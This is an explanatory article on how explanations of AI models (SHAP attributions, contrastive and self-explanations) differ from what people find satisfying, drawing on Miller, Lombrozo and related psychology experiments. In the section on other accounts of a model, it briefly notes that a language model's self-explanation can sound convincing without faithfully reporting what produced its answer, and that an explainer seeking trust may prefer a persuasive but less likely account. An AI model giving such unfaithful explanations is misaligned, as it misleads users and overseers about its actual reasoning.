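# Human explanations and model explanations: why what satisfies people can differ from what a model did

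## What people and programs give in answer to "why"

An explanation of an AI model is an account of why the model gave a particular output, or of how it arrives at its outputs in general. Programmers built explanations into the expert systems of the 1980s. The subject returned in the 2010s as explainable AI, once the most accurate models had become too complicated for even specialists to follow. By then, philosophers and psychologists had written a good deal about how people explain things to each other. Researchers in the two areas judge explanations by different standards. People tend to like explanations that are simple and broad and that make them feel they have learned something. An explanation of a model must also report accurately what the model computed. It can help the listener while misreporting the model, or describe the model accurately without helping the listener.

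### A refusal in numbers

Suppose a bank screens loan applications with a program that takes each applicant's income and existing debt and returns a probability of refusal. One applicant has a low income and high debt. The program returns 0.8 for her, the bank turns her down, and she asks why.

A common answer in explainable AI is an attribution, a set of scores for how much each part of an input contributed to the model's output. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed what has become one of the most widely used methods, SHAP. It borrows a formula from cooperative game theory, the Shapley value, which divides a team's winnings among its members according to what each one brought. In SHAP the features of the input stand in for the team members, and the model's output stands in for the winnings. The score of feature *i* is

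$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\bigr]$$

Here *F* is the set of all features, *S* is any group of features that leaves out *i*, and *f(S)* is the model's expected output when only the features in *S* are known. The term in square brackets is the change in expected output when *i* is added to *S*. The fraction in front is the share of all possible orderings of the features in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. A feature's score is therefore its average contribution over all orderings.

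For the loan program the formula needs four numbers.

| What is known about the applicant | Probability of refusal |
|---|---|
| Neither feature | 0.3 |
| Low income only | 0.5 |
| High debt only | 0.4 |
| Low income and high debt | 0.8 |

Two features can be added in two orders, and each order has a weight of one half. Low income adds 0.2 if it comes first (from 0.3 to 0.5) and 0.4 if it comes second (from 0.4 to 0.8), so its score is 0.3. High debt adds 0.1 if it comes first and 0.3 if it comes second, so its score is 0.2. The two scores sum to 0.5, which equals the rise from 0.3 to 0.8.

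The scores sum to the output, a property Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. They add two other properties, missingness and consistency. Missingness means that a feature absent from the input scores zero. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, regardless of the other features, its score must not fall. They proved that among all explanations that give each feature one number and add the numbers up, only the Shapley formula has all three properties. The theorem does not address whether one number per feature is enough.

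In the loan program, low income alone adds 0.2 and high debt alone adds 0.1, but together they add 0.5. The extra 0.2 is an interaction. The usual measure takes the output with both features, subtracts the output with each alone and adds back the output with neither, which gives here 0.8 − 0.5 − 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.2. Shapley scores split this interaction equally between the features, as *From Economic Explanation to Performance Improvement in Machine-Learning Portfolios* (2026) shows in a decomposition meant for investment models. Income's score of 0.3 is therefore its own 0.2 plus half of the interaction, and debt's score of 0.2 is its own 0.1 plus the other half. Nobody can recover this breakdown from the scores, because a program with probabilities of 0.3, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.8 in the same four rows has the same scores but no interaction. Yet removing the high debt would lower the applicant's probability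 by 0.3 in the original program and by only 0.2 in the other.

Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, examined how often this happens in practice, using eight real datasets and six families of model. Oh compared each feature's effect on its own with its effect alongside the case's other features, and assigned one of six labels, such as "standalone" when the two effects agree or "reversed" when they point in opposite directions. Between 45 and 57 per cent of feature pairs with nearly identical SHAP values received different labels. In a model of medical insurance charges, smoking had a large effect on its own, while the part of its effect that came from interaction changed sign at a body-mass index of 30. The exact percentages depend on where Oh set the threshold for an effect worth counting, but the loss of information follows from the arithmetic and does not depend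 on that threshold.

SHAP scores also depend on how the features that aren't "known" are filled in. Most models cannot run with a blank in the input, so SHAP fills it by averaging over other cases. If the average runs over all applicants, it may include combinations that almost never occur, such as a tiny income with an enormous mortgage, and the program's output for them means little. If it runs only over applicants who share the known features, the combinations stay realistic, but a feature that the program never reads can get a score because it carries information about features that the program does read. The right average depends, as Oh notes, on whether the explanation should be true to the model or true to the data.

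### A refusal in words

Suppose a loan officer answers instead, after the applicant has mentioned that her brother, on the same salary, got the same loan in the spring. "He'd finished paying for his car," the officer says. "You still owe most of yours, and on your salary that doesn't leave enough for our instalments."

Research on everyday explanation partly shows what makes people recognise an answer as an explanation. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science and reported four findings for people who build AI systems. Explanations are contrastive, because people want to know why one thing happened and not another. They are selective, because people cite only one or two of many causes. They appeal to causes more than to probabilities. They are also social, because the explainer fits them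 to what the listener already believes.

The contrast matters most because it changes which answer is correct. Miller follows the philosopher Peter Lipton in calling the event that happened the "fact" and the event the questioner had in mind instead the "foil". Suppose someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving it shut, but a poor one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, since being hot was a reason for that too. Lipton's rule is to cite a cause of the fact with no counterpart in the history of the foil.

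The applicant supplied a foil when she mentioned her brother. His income is the same as hers, so by Lipton's rule only her debt explains the difference. SHAP nevertheless gives income the higher score. The two answers don't contradict each other, because SHAP uses a different foil, the 0.3 that the program would return on average with nothing known about the applicant. It makes that comparison whatever she wanted to know. Holding income fixed and measuring the step from 0.5 to 0.8, which credits debt with 0.3, would come closer to her question. But this still compares her with an average over low earners with all sorts of debts, rather than with her brother, who has no car loan.

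People explain an event by picking out what was abnormal about it. Miller cites a chart that the psychologist Denis Hilton drew of a story about a fatal car accident, which contained more than 20 events and 30 causes in a few paragraphs, all of them relevant. Similarly, the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 because its seals were faulty and because there is oxygen in the atmosphere, but everyone cites the seals, since oxygen is present at every launch. Miller adds that the oxygen is a certain cause and the seals only a likely one. People leave out the more certain cause because it is uninformative. An attribution, by contrast, gives every feature a score. If there are two hundred features, somebody has to shorten the list. The obvious way is to keep the features with the largest scores, but these may not be the ones a person would find abnormal.

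The comparison is less one-sided on causes. In Miller's example, a student who asks why she got 50 per cent in an exam will not be satisfied to hear that most students did, and an applicant would be no happier to hear that people like her often default. SHAP scores are better than that because they show how this program's output changes as facts about this applicant are added. But they leave out any link between debt and repayment, which the officer supplied with "doesn't leave enough for our instalments". Miller distinguishes attributing causes from explaining. Extracting the causes of a decision and displaying them is attribution, and the viewer still has to build an explanation from them.

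Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), in *Explainable AI*, recommend that designers treat explanation as conversation and follow the philosopher Paul Grice's rules for it, such as saying no more than is necessary and only what is relevant. The officer did not tell the applicant that banks look at income, because the applicant already knew. A SHAP score, by contrast, is the same for every reader. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quality Without Usefulness* that understanding it also requires statistical training that many of the intended readers lack. For this reason, a growing number of systems use a language model to rewrite the scores as prose.

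In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, a set of interviews with professionals in cardiovascular care, most participants liked SHAP charts, though several could not understand the axes until somebody explained them. In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025), 63 surgeons and physicians made decisions in short written cases before and after seeing the output of a decision-support system. They accepted the output more readily with a clinical explanation than with SHAP scores or no explanation. But acceptance measures persuasion, and a doctor can accept advice without understanding the model any better. One clinician in the interviews approved of a chart because it ranked a certain blood marker highest: "That matches what I would have guessed at first glance." The clinician would have had the same reason to approve of a chart that ranked the marker highest but misreported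 the model.

In 2017, the people who built explanation methods took little notice of research on how people explain things. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg looked at 17 papers on explainable AI from a workshop's reading list. Eleven cited no experimental research of this kind, and one based its method on it. The sample is small and old, and they offered it only as an illustration.

The officer's reply could satisfy all four of Miller's findings and still be wrong about the program, because the program made the decision and the officer may know no more about how it works than the applicant does. The reply may be only what Miller calls a justification, an account of why a decision is good that need not describe how anyone reached it.

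### How far contrast improves an explanation

Miller's review presents contrast as perhaps its most important lesson for AI. It also reports an objection from the philosophers Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber, who hold that some why-questions have no foil, particularly those asked out of curiosity about how a fact fits into the world. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, tested experimentally whether contrast makes an explanation better, using software agents that choose their actions by consulting explicit beliefs and goals.

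Winikoff's method finds the reasons for such an agent's actions in a tree of goals, conditions and preferences. In one example, an agent that wants coffee fetches its own staff card to use the kitchen. The full answer to "why did you get your own card?" has six parts, including that the agent wanted kitchen coffee, that a colleague with a coffee machine was out of her office and that the agent preferred kitchen coffee to coffee from a shop. If the question is made contrastive by adding "instead of a colleague's card?", the method removes the parts that are irrelevant to that choice, leaving only that the agent had its own card and preferred using it. In tests on 1,000 randomly generated trees, the typical contrastive answer stayed about the same length while full answers grew past ten parts.

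Winikoff then recruited people online and analysed 104 of the 161 responses, dropping the rest for failed attention checks or inconsistent answers. The participants read about three actions of a robot that makes pancakes and three of a search-and-rescue drone. One group saw full explanations, another saw contrastive ones and a third saw none. At the end, all participants compared the full and contrastive explanations for each of the six actions.

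People preferred the contrastive version for two of the robot's six actions. For instance, when the robot mixed the ingredients by hand, they liked "because I do not have a mixer" better than a version that also mentioned wanting to make pancakes. They preferred the full version for the next two actions and had no significant preference for the last two. Each group rated the quality of the only version it had seen, and these ratings did not differ for any of the six actions. With about 35 people in a group, the study could have missed a modest difference in quality, but probably not a large one.

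People preferred the full version in two cases. In the first, a robot flipped a pancake with a spatula, and the contrastive explanation was "because I have a spatula". The foil was flipping the pancake by tossing it, so the method had removed the fact that the first side was done. Winikoff suggests that readers had a different foil in mind, and they may well have wondered why the robot flipped the pancake at that moment. The second case looks similar. A drone flew to a charging station, and the contrastive version explained that it did so instead of charging on the spot because it was not at the station. This left out the low battery, which most people would want to hear about. These results are evidence against using the wrong foil more than against contrastive explanation itself. They also leave open whether people who preferred the contrastive version liked the contrast or just the brevity,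 because that version was always shorter.

Trust followed a different pattern from preference. People who read contrastive explanations trusted both systems more than people who read full ones, by about half a point on a five-point scale. For two of the actions, people who read no explanation were more confident that the system had done the right thing than people who read the full one. Both kinds of explanation were equally accurate because they came from the tree that drove the agent, but the contrastive ones contained only part of the information in the full ones, so the people who trusted the agent more had learned less about it.

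If the right foil matters so much, a program that explains itself needs a way to find it. The bank robber Willie Sutton, asked why he robbed banks, is supposed to have said "because that's where the money is", which explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but not why he robbed at all. Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, begin with this story and study how people avoid Sutton's mistake. They gave 200 people 15 short scenes, such as one in which Sally opens a window in a hot room. One group chose the alternative they thought someone asking "Why did Sally open the window?" had in mind. Other groups judged what was likely to happen next, which alternative was closest to what happened, or what could have happened instead. Judgements of what could have happened instead correlated best with the choice of foil, at 0.82, against 0.62 for closeness and 0.58 for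 what was likely beforehand. People seem to work out the foil by looking back from the event at what could have happened instead.

Besch and Gerstenberg gave the same scenes to four language models, the newest of which was OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 2025. Llama-3.1-70B's most frequent choice of foil matched people's in 12 of the 15 scenes, and GPT-5.2's matched in 10. Two much smaller models matched in six and five scenes, and guessing among the three options would give five. The models' choices also fitted poorly with their own judgements of what could have happened instead. A model may therefore answer "why" fluently but address a different contrast from the one the person asking had in mind.

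### Other accounts of a model

Model explanations take several forms besides scores for a list of features. A saliency map is an attribution for an image, drawn as a heat map over the pixels. A rationale is a selected part of the input, such as a few words of a film review, offered as the basis of the output. Language models can give a self-explanation, the model's own account in words of why it gave an answer. Many also write reasoning text, the step-by-step text that comes before the answer. Some researchers describe what particular components inside a network compute.

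Some of these forms, such as SHAP scores, resemble the table of four probabilities, and others, such as self-explanations, resemble the loan officer's answer. SHAP scores are calculated from the program's outputs, but a person explaining a decision wouldn't offer them unprompted. A self-explanation can name the right foil, pick out the abnormal cause and suit the listener without being faithful, that is, without accurately reporting what produced the answer. Miller notes that the explainer's and the listener's interests may differ. If the purpose of an explanation is to win trust, a convincing but less likely explanation may serve the explainer better than the true cause, even though the listener wanted to understand the decision.

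The applicant might well rate the officer's reply five out of five and the pair of scores two. Her ratings would be good evidence of what she finds satisfying. Researchers and companies, however, often collect such ratings to show that a method explains a model, which raises the question of what a high rating shows about the model.

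## What people look for in an explanation: simplicity and breadth

A rating records how good an explanation seems to the person giving it, and the properties that raise ratings are known as explanatory virtues. In *Explanatory Preferences Shape Learning and Inference* (2016), the psychologist Tania Lombrozo reviews the evidence on two of them, simplicity and breadth. Roughly, a simple explanation makes few assumptions and a broad one accounts for many facts. Children, untrained adults and scholars value both. When the Edge Foundation asked academics, writers and artists in 2012 for their favourite "deep, elegant, or beautiful explanation", nearly 200 replied, and they repeatedly gave simplicity as a reason.

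Lombrozo's central claim is that people use simplicity and breadth to come up with explanations as well as to judge them, and that explaining something therefore changes what they infer about it. This builds on "inference to the best explanation", which the philosopher Gilbert Harman described in 1965. A person who reasons this way notices that one hypothesis would explain the evidence better than any rival and concludes that it is true. For example, a detective may decide that the butler did it because nothing else makes sense of the clues. If people often reason this way, whatever makes an explanation seem good will also make it seem true. Two people who study the same facts may also reach different conclusions if only one of them is trying to explain the facts.

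### One disease or two

A preference for simple explanations is hard to separate from a sensible preference for likely ones. In an early experiment, people read that a woman was tired, had gained weight and had an upset stomach. They preferred pregnancy as an explanation over a combination of a virus, glandular fever and a lack of exercise. But three independent causes are usually less likely than one, so they may have chosen pregnancy only because it was more likely.

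Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, separated simplicity from probability by inventing diseases whose frequencies she could set. University students imagined they were doctors on the planet Zorg, where an alien called Treda has sore minttels and purple spots. Tritchet's syndrome always causes both symptoms. Morad's disease always causes sore minttels but never spots, and a Humel infection always causes spots but never sore minttels. The students chose the "most satisfying" explanation. When they knew nothing about how common the diseases were, 96 per cent chose Tritchet's syndrome alone.

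Many of them said that one disease was likelier than two. That is right if the diseases are equally rare, but it may be wrong otherwise. For example, if the syndrome affects one alien in 1,000 and each of the other diseases independently affects one in 10, the chance of having both of the other diseases is 1/10 × 1/10, or one in 100. The syndrome and the pair of diseases would each cause both symptoms with certainty, so only their frequencies matter, and having the two diseases is ten times as likely as having the syndrome.

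In the next experiment, Lombrozo gave 144 students the frequency of each disease among 750 aliens. The syndrome always affected 50 of them, while the other two diseases ranged from rare to very common across eight versions. She then repeated four versions with 108 new participants, who had to form their own impression of the frequencies from slides of 75 aliens being tested for each disease, instead of being given figures.

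| Odds of the syndrome against both other diseases | Aliens with each of the other diseases, out of 750 | Chose the syndrome after reading figures | Chose the syndrome after watching slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 to 1 | 50 and 50 | 94% | 96% |
| 9 to 10 | 195 and 214 | 89% | 59% |
| 1 to 2 | 268 and 280 | 67% | 56% |
| 1 to 10 | 610 and 620 | 39% | 41% |

Most people chose the two diseases only when these were ten times as likely as the syndrome. Lombrozo tested no odds between three to one and ten to one, so the switch may happen below ten to one. Her statistical analysis gives a better measure. People who read the figures behaved as if the syndrome started with an advantage of about four to one, which they then adjusted correctly for the frequencies. When the syndrome was half as likely as the two diseases, for instance, this advantage made the odds two to one in its favour, and two thirds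 of people chose it. For people who watched the slides, the advantage was about two to one. Each percentage is rough, because only 18 people read each version and 27 watched each set of slides, but the overall pattern appeared in both experiments.

Difficulty with the arithmetic does not explain the result. Of the students who were given figures, 69 per cent solved a problem that required multiplying two probabilities, and those who solved it were hardly more likely than the others to choose the two diseases. About half of all the students cited probability to justify their choice. They seem to have cared about how likely each explanation was but to have used simplicity as part of how they judged that.

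Afterwards, the students who had watched slides estimated how common each disease was. The syndrome's true frequency was about 7 per cent. When the odds were two to one against the syndrome, people who chose it anyway put its frequency at 19 per cent on average, while those who chose the two diseases put it at 8 per cent. At ten to one against, the averages were 29 and 10 per cent. The second gap alone could be due to chance, but the two gaps together are unlikely to be. The two groups' estimates for the other diseases did not differ reliably, so the people who chose the syndrome were not simply worse at estimating.

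Finally, Lombrozo told 24 people how many aliens had each pair of diseases. Fifty had the syndrome and about 73 had both of the others. Only 17 per cent chose the syndrome, compared with 61 per cent at the same odds in the earlier experiment. Another group did not get this information but had to pick the "most likely" explanation instead of the most satisfying, and 46 per cent chose the syndrome. Stating the combined probability therefore reduced the preference for the syndrome more than asking which explanation was most likely. People relied on simplicity when they would otherwise have had to work out the odds themselves.

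Lombrozo reports in her review that children between four and six also favour a single common cause and adjust for frequency. Adults who did the children's task, in which the numbers and the mechanism were easier to see, showed no preference for simplicity.

### Which causes people count

On Zorg, the simpler explanation had both fewer causes and fewer unexplained causes. Pacer and Lombrozo, in *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root* (2017), show how these two counts can differ. Suppose that a patient is tired and losing weight because of insomnia and a poor appetite. An explanation in which the insomnia and poor appetite arose separately has two causes, both unexplained. An explanation in which depression produced them both has three causes, but only the depression is unexplained. People should therefore prefer the explanation with depression if they count only unexplained causes, but not if they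 count all causes.

Pacer and Lombrozo tested this with alien diseases arranged in the same way, and 83 per cent of people chose the explanation with three causes. Another group chose between a disease that arose by itself and the same disease caused by an earlier one. Both explanations contain one unexplained cause, and people split about evenly, with 44 per cent choosing the longer one. Only 36 people passed the reading checks, but a second experiment with 291 people showed the same pattern. In that experiment, people first saw test results for 120 aliens. Even when those results favoured separate causes by two to one, 69 per cent chose the common cause. People therefore seem to judge simplicity by the number of unexplained causes, and a longer explanation can be simpler in that sense.

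A third experiment tested whether people chose a disease because they remembered it as more frequent than it was, or chose it first and then misremembered. Pacer and Lombrozo asked some people to explain Treda's symptoms before recalling the frequencies, and asked others to recall first. Among people who chose the common cause when the evidence did not favour it, those who explained first misremembered the evidence more strongly in its favour, so explaining distorted their memory.

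Pacer and Lombrozo suggest that people favour a common cause because knowing about it is useful. For example, treating depression might improve both sleep and appetite, and "depression" is easier to remember and pass on than a list of ailments. If so, the preference should weaken when the common cause rarely produces its effects, and in a fourth experiment it did. Even when the link was very weak, though, about half of people still chose the common cause, more than the third expected from the frequencies alone.

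Few people knew they were doing this. In the second experiment, only 8 per cent mentioned simplicity when asked to justify their choice, and most of those had chosen the explanation with fewer causes in total, whether or not it had fewer unexplained causes. The preference doesn't look like carelessness, because the analysis excluded people who failed the reading checks, around half of those recruited.

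### Breadth

The philosopher Paul Thagard defined breadth by saying that a hypothesis that explains two pieces of evidence is better, other things being equal, than one that explains only one. Like simplicity, breadth is easy to confuse with probability. Pregnancy explains all of Cheryl's symptoms and a stomach virus explains only her nausea, but her other symptoms are also evidence that she is pregnant. Lombrozo describes one study that avoided this problem by telling people that the patient definitely had the disease. They still judged a disease to be a better explanation when it accounted for three symptoms than when it accounted for one, so they must have valued breadth for some reason other than probability.

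The best evidence on breadth comes from experiments in which people try to explain things. In one set of studies, adults saw drawings of eight robot-like creatures, four labelled "glorp" and four "drent". Most glorps had square bodies and most drents had round ones, but this obvious rule fitted only six of the eight. A less obvious rule fitted them all, since glorps had pointed feet and drents had flat ones. Some participants had to explain, without feedback, why each creature might belong to its group. Others described the creatures, thought aloud or studied them however they liked. Those who explained were more likely to discover the foot rule, while the others tended to stop at the body rule.

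Later studies found a similar effect in children learning about causes. In one, children aged three to five watched as three blocks were placed on a machine that only some of them switched on. Half of the children explained why each block did or did not work, and the other half only reported whether it did. The experimenter then showed them a part hidden inside one working block and asked which of the other two blocks had the same part. One looked identical to the first block but had not worked, and the other looked different but had worked. Children who had explained were more likely to choose the other working block. Explaining can also strengthen the preference for simplicity. Five-year-olds asked to explain two events later made inferences that fitted a single common cause more often than those asked only to report them. Four-year-olds guessed whether or not they had explained, and six-year-olds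 favoured the common cause even without being asked to explain.

Researchers tested whether explaining does more than make people pay attention. They gave adults a set of examples that no single rule covered, so people had to memorise each one to sort them all correctly. People who explained the examples learned more slowly and made more mistakes than people who did not. More attention should have helped them, but they seem to have kept searching for a broad rule that did not exist. Someone who asks why a model treats eight applicants as it does could make the same mistake and settle on a tidy pattern when the model follows none.

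People like an explanation that covers more of what they know, but they like it less if it also predicts something unusual they have not checked. Suppose one disease always raises a patient's alanine level, and another always raises both alanine and valine. The alanine result is high and the valine result has not arrived. If the diseases are equally common, they are equally likely given these results, yet people tend to choose the one that affects only alanine. They may assume the missing result is probably normal, because abnormal results are rare, and then treat that guess as evidence.

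### When people prefer a complex explanation

Experiments with invented diseases are easy to control, but the explanations they test are unusual. Jeffrey Zemla and colleagues (2017) had people rate everyday explanations that others had written, and found that people preferred complex ones. Lim's doctoral dissertation, *Easy Explanations or Elaborate Elucidations* (2018), tries to reconcile this with Lombrozo's results by proposing that people want an explanation to be about as complex as the event it explains. Lim found support for this when he re-examined the materials of earlier studies, and when he asked people to predict how complex a satisfying explanation would be, to write their own explanations and to rate other people's. Data from Amazon.com also supported the proposal. On this view, one disease seems enough to explain an alien's two symptoms because the event is simple, while a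 single reason for a war or a divorce seems to leave something out.

Matching may itself be a judgement about probability, since complicated events probably do have more causes. Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019), in *Simplicity and Complexity Preferences in Causal Explanation*, work out how such a judgement might go. Their starting point is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence. For two explanations *A* and *B* of some data, it can be written

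$$\frac{P(A\mid \text{data})}{P(B\mid \text{data})}=\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}\times\frac{P(\text{data}\mid A)}{P(\text{data}\mid B)}$$

The first fraction on the right compares the explanations' prior probabilities, meaning how probable they were beforehand. The second compares their fit, meaning how probable each makes the data. Suppose that a plane crashes, either because its landing system failed or because its wings and its engine both failed. If each failure has a chance of one in 1,000, the single failure starts out 1,000 times as probable as the double one. If either would certainly cause a crash, the fit is equal and the single failure remains 1,000 times as probable. Now suppose that witnesses also saw black smoke coming from the engine. If a landing failure would produce a crash with such smoke only once in 10,000 times, while the double failure would always produce it, the odds of the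 single failure against the double one become 1,000 × 1/10,000, or one to ten, so the more complex explanation is now better.

Johnson and colleagues propose that when people don't know the probabilities, they take simplicity as a sign of high prior probability and complexity as a sign of good fit to the evidence. They tested this by asking people about fictional elves who could have either one disease that causes two symptoms or two diseases that cause one symptom each. People answered on a scale from −5 (one disease) to +5 (two diseases). They judged a randomly chosen elf more likely to have the one disease (average −2.2), but they thought an elf with the two diseases was more likely to show both symptoms than an elf with the one disease (+1.4).

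This account predicts that people will prefer simple explanations less strongly when causes do not always produce their effects, because it is then harder to judge how well an explanation fits. Johnson and colleagues found this weaker preference, and also found that people expected physical events to have simpler causes than social ones. For social events, such as a volleyball team's good teamwork, people no longer thought a single cause more probable beforehand, and they judged that two causes fitted better. When asked for an overall judgment, people on average still chose the simple explanation in every domain, though less firmly for social events.

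The link between complexity and fit is less secure. In *Simplicity as a Cue to Probability*, Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022) asked 233 people similar questions about aliens and found that they thought the simple explanation fitted better. Participants put the chance of both symptoms at 81 per cent if the alien had one disease and 66 per cent if it had two. In a further study, Vrantsidis and Lombrozo reproduced both this result and the opposite one, and traced the difference to what each story's wording implied about whether the causes act independently.

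How strongly people prefer simple explanations also depends on how the causes are arranged. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, an experiment with 544 adults, found the strongest preference when people could explain two independent effects with either one cause or two. The preference was modest when the two causes had to act together to produce one effect, and it reversed under a third arrangement. The Zorg experiments used the first arrangement, so their four-to-one advantage for simplicity is probably near the top of the range.

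Some machine-learning programs learn rules from data, such as "if the applicant has high debt, refuse the loan", and their builders have long assumed that shorter rules are easier to interpret. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, collected nearly 3,000 judgements from 390 people on how plausible they found learned rules in four subject areas. A rule is plausible, roughly, if a person would accept it as an explanation of the prediction. People did not prefer shorter rules in any of the areas, and in two of them they preferred longer ones.

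This need not conflict with the disease experiments, because a condition in a rule differs from an assumed cause. Each extra disease is another thing a doctor has to assume. But if a bank adds "and low income" to its rule, the applicant can check that her income is low, and the rule seems to rest on more evidence. Fürnkranz and colleagues also connect their result to known reasoning errors such as the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed description to be more probable than a vaguer one that includes it, even though this is impossible. A longer rule may therefore convince people for a bad reason. Either way, shortening a model's rules may make them less convincing.

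Length can also impress people when it adds nothing. Lombrozo's review cites studies in which adults preferred longer explanations of psychological findings, and in which irrelevant neuroscience made bad explanations seem less bad to non-experts. But in an experiment described in Lombrozo's chapter *Explanation*, people read about a scientist's model of how distant galaxies produce bursts of gamma rays. They were more willing to call the model an explanation if someone had understood it than if it was too complicated for anyone to understand. The possibility of someone understanding it one day was not enough.

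### Whether the taste for simplicity is a mistake

In the ten-to-one version of the Zorg task, people who chose the syndrome were probably wrong, but several arguments suggest that preferring simpler explanations serves people well outside the experiment.

One argument for preferring simpler explanations is that when causes are rare and independent, each additional cause makes an explanation much less probable. The argument is weaker when causes are common. If two independent conditions each affect nine people in ten, 81 per cent of people have both and only 18 per cent have exactly one. In the ten-to-one version of Zorg, each of the two diseases similarly affected more than 80 per cent of aliens. The students may have applied an assumption that works on Earth, where most diseases are rare. The frequencies they were given also already showed how often the two diseases would occur together,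 so anyone who favours the single-disease explanation further for its simplicity counts the same consideration twice.

Another argument, called the Bayesian Occam's razor, uses a different sense of simplicity, in which a simple hypothesis is an inflexible one. Suppose two theories seem equally credible, but one has 2 versions and the other has 20, and each version of a theory predicts a different result. If belief is shared equally among the versions of each theory, each version of the first gets 1/4 of the total and each version of the second gets 1/40. If exactly one version of each theory predicted the observed result, the version from the first theory is ten times as probable as the version from the second, even though neither theory was favoured at the start for being simpler. The flexible theory loses because its share of belief was spread over more possible results. Bayesian reasoning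 therefore favours inflexible hypotheses, but this does not show that explanations with fewer causes are always more probable, since a theory with one cause can be very flexible.

Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2020), in *From Probability to Consilience*, go further and argue that the explanatory virtues are parts of Bayes' rule. They take the logarithm of the probability of an explanation *E* given facts *x*, which turns multiplication into addition, and split it into four terms:

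$$\log p(E\mid x)=\underbrace{\sum_i \log p(x_i\mid E)}_{\text{descriptiveness}}+\underbrace{\log\frac{p(x\mid E)}{\prod_i p(x_i\mid E)}}_{\text{co-explanation}}+\underbrace{\sum_j \log T_j(E)}_{\text{theoretical values}}+\underbrace{\log \pi(E)}_{\text{context}}$$

(The formula omits a constant that is the same for every explanation.) Descriptiveness measures how well the explanation predicts each fact separately, and co-explanation measures how much better it predicts the facts together. The theoretical values *T* are qualities that a person can judge before seeing any facts. They include simplicity and unification, which is how far an explanation can be expected to tie facts together. Unification is therefore close to breadth. The last term covers anything else that makes the explanation more or less likely in the circumstances.

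Suppose one disease produces two symptoms together half of the time and neither symptom otherwise. A rival explanation is that two independent diseases each produce one of the symptoms half of the time. Both explanations give each symptom a probability of 1/2, so they are equally descriptive. But the single disease gives the pair a probability of 1/2, while the two diseases give it 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/4. This twofold difference is entirely due to co-explanation.

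On this view, people go wrong when they give one of the terms too much weight. Wojtowicz and DeDeo give the example of a conspiracy theorist, who achieves a great deal of co-explanation by tying every fact to every other, but has to suppose many hidden connections to do it. A believer who valued simplicity more would find the theory less attractive. The decomposition shows that a person who weighed the virtues correctly would reason as Bayes' rule requires, but not that people actually weigh them correctly. The students in the Zorg study weighed them incorrectly.

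Some philosophers think people may be right to depart from Bayes' rule, and propose giving a bonus to whichever hypothesis explains the evidence best. Bayes' rule keeps average error lowest in the long run, but in computer simulations the rule with the bonus can do better for someone who needs to be mostly right soon. Lombrozo's review treats this as a serious alternative. It also notes that models predict people's inferences better when they include how good people find each explanation than when they calculate probabilities alone.

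Recent experiments suggest that people use simplicity to judge explanations accurately, not mainly to save effort. *Simplicity is Used to Promote Accuracy (vs. Efficiency) in Explanation Evaluations* reports two studies in which 766 people compared an explanation with one cause and an explanation with two, some aiming to be accurate and others to be efficient. Those aiming for accuracy used simplicity more, whereas the opposite would be expected if people used it mainly to save effort. They generally combined it with information about probability rather than using it as a substitute, and people who used it gave slower but more accurate answers. The link with accuracy does not prove that simplicity helped, because careful people may both take longer and consider more things.

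But accuracy cannot fully explain why people prefer simple explanations. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo had some participants rate how probable each explanation was and others rate how satisfying it was. After they controlled for each person's own estimates of prior probability and fit, the simple explanation still scored about 27 points higher on both measures, on a scale of 100. In a second study, they gave participants numbers for prior probability and fit. Simplicity then had less influence on how probable people thought an explanation was, but about as much as before on how satisfying they found it. People can therefore find a simple explanation more satisfying without thinking it correspondingly more likely to be true. They may like it because it is easier to understand or remember. Lombrozo points out that the explanation that is most persuasive or easiest to remember may not be the one that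 best helps people predict what will happen next.

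## Whether a satisfying explanation teaches anything

Psychologists measure three effects of an explanation separately, because any of them can occur without the others. Explanatory satisfaction is the feeling that an explanation has answered the question, and researchers usually record it as a rating. Perceived learning is how much a person believes the explanation taught her, which is also recorded as a rating. Tested learning is what she can show afterwards, for example by answering questions about the explanation or repeating it from memory. If the loan applicant gives the officer's reply five out of five, her rating records satisfaction, but it doesn't show whether she could tell a friend which applicants the program refuses.

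### Two accounts of satisfaction

A good explanation is pleasant to receive, and the pleasure encourages people to look for more. The psychologist Alison Gopnik has compared it to orgasm, since it encourages people to find out how the world works much as orgasm encourages them to reproduce. Liquin and Lombrozo (2022), in *Motivated to learn*, ask how closely this pleasure depends on learning. On the aligned motivation account, an explanation satisfies people to the extent that it teaches them something new, useful and relevant to their question. On the brute motivation account, satisfaction rewards people for seeking explanations in general, and what makes one explanation more satisfying than another has little to do with what it teaches. They compare the two accounts to two views of appetite. People might crave the most nourishing foods, or might crave foods more or less regardless of nourishment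 and stay healthy because craving makes them eat.

If satisfaction is aligned with learning, it should rise with both how much people think they learned and how much they learned according to tests. It should also direct people's curiosity towards questions that follow from the explanation. Liquin and Lombrozo tested these predictions in five studies with 1,629 adults recruited online in the United States.

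### Satisfaction and the feeling of having learned

In one study, 184 people each read four answers from a children's book of facts, such as why some stars explode. In another, 396 people each read one answer from an introductory textbook. Both groups rated how satisfying each answer was, along with its other qualities, on seven-point scales. The table shows how strongly each quality predicted satisfaction, holding fixed the other qualities and people's interest in and knowledge of the topic. A value of 0.31 means a rating one standard deviation higher on that quality went with satisfaction 0.31 standard deviations higher. Values in brackets could be due to chance.

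| Quality of the answer | Children's book | Textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| It taught me something new | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| There is something to learn from it | 0.31 | (0.07) |
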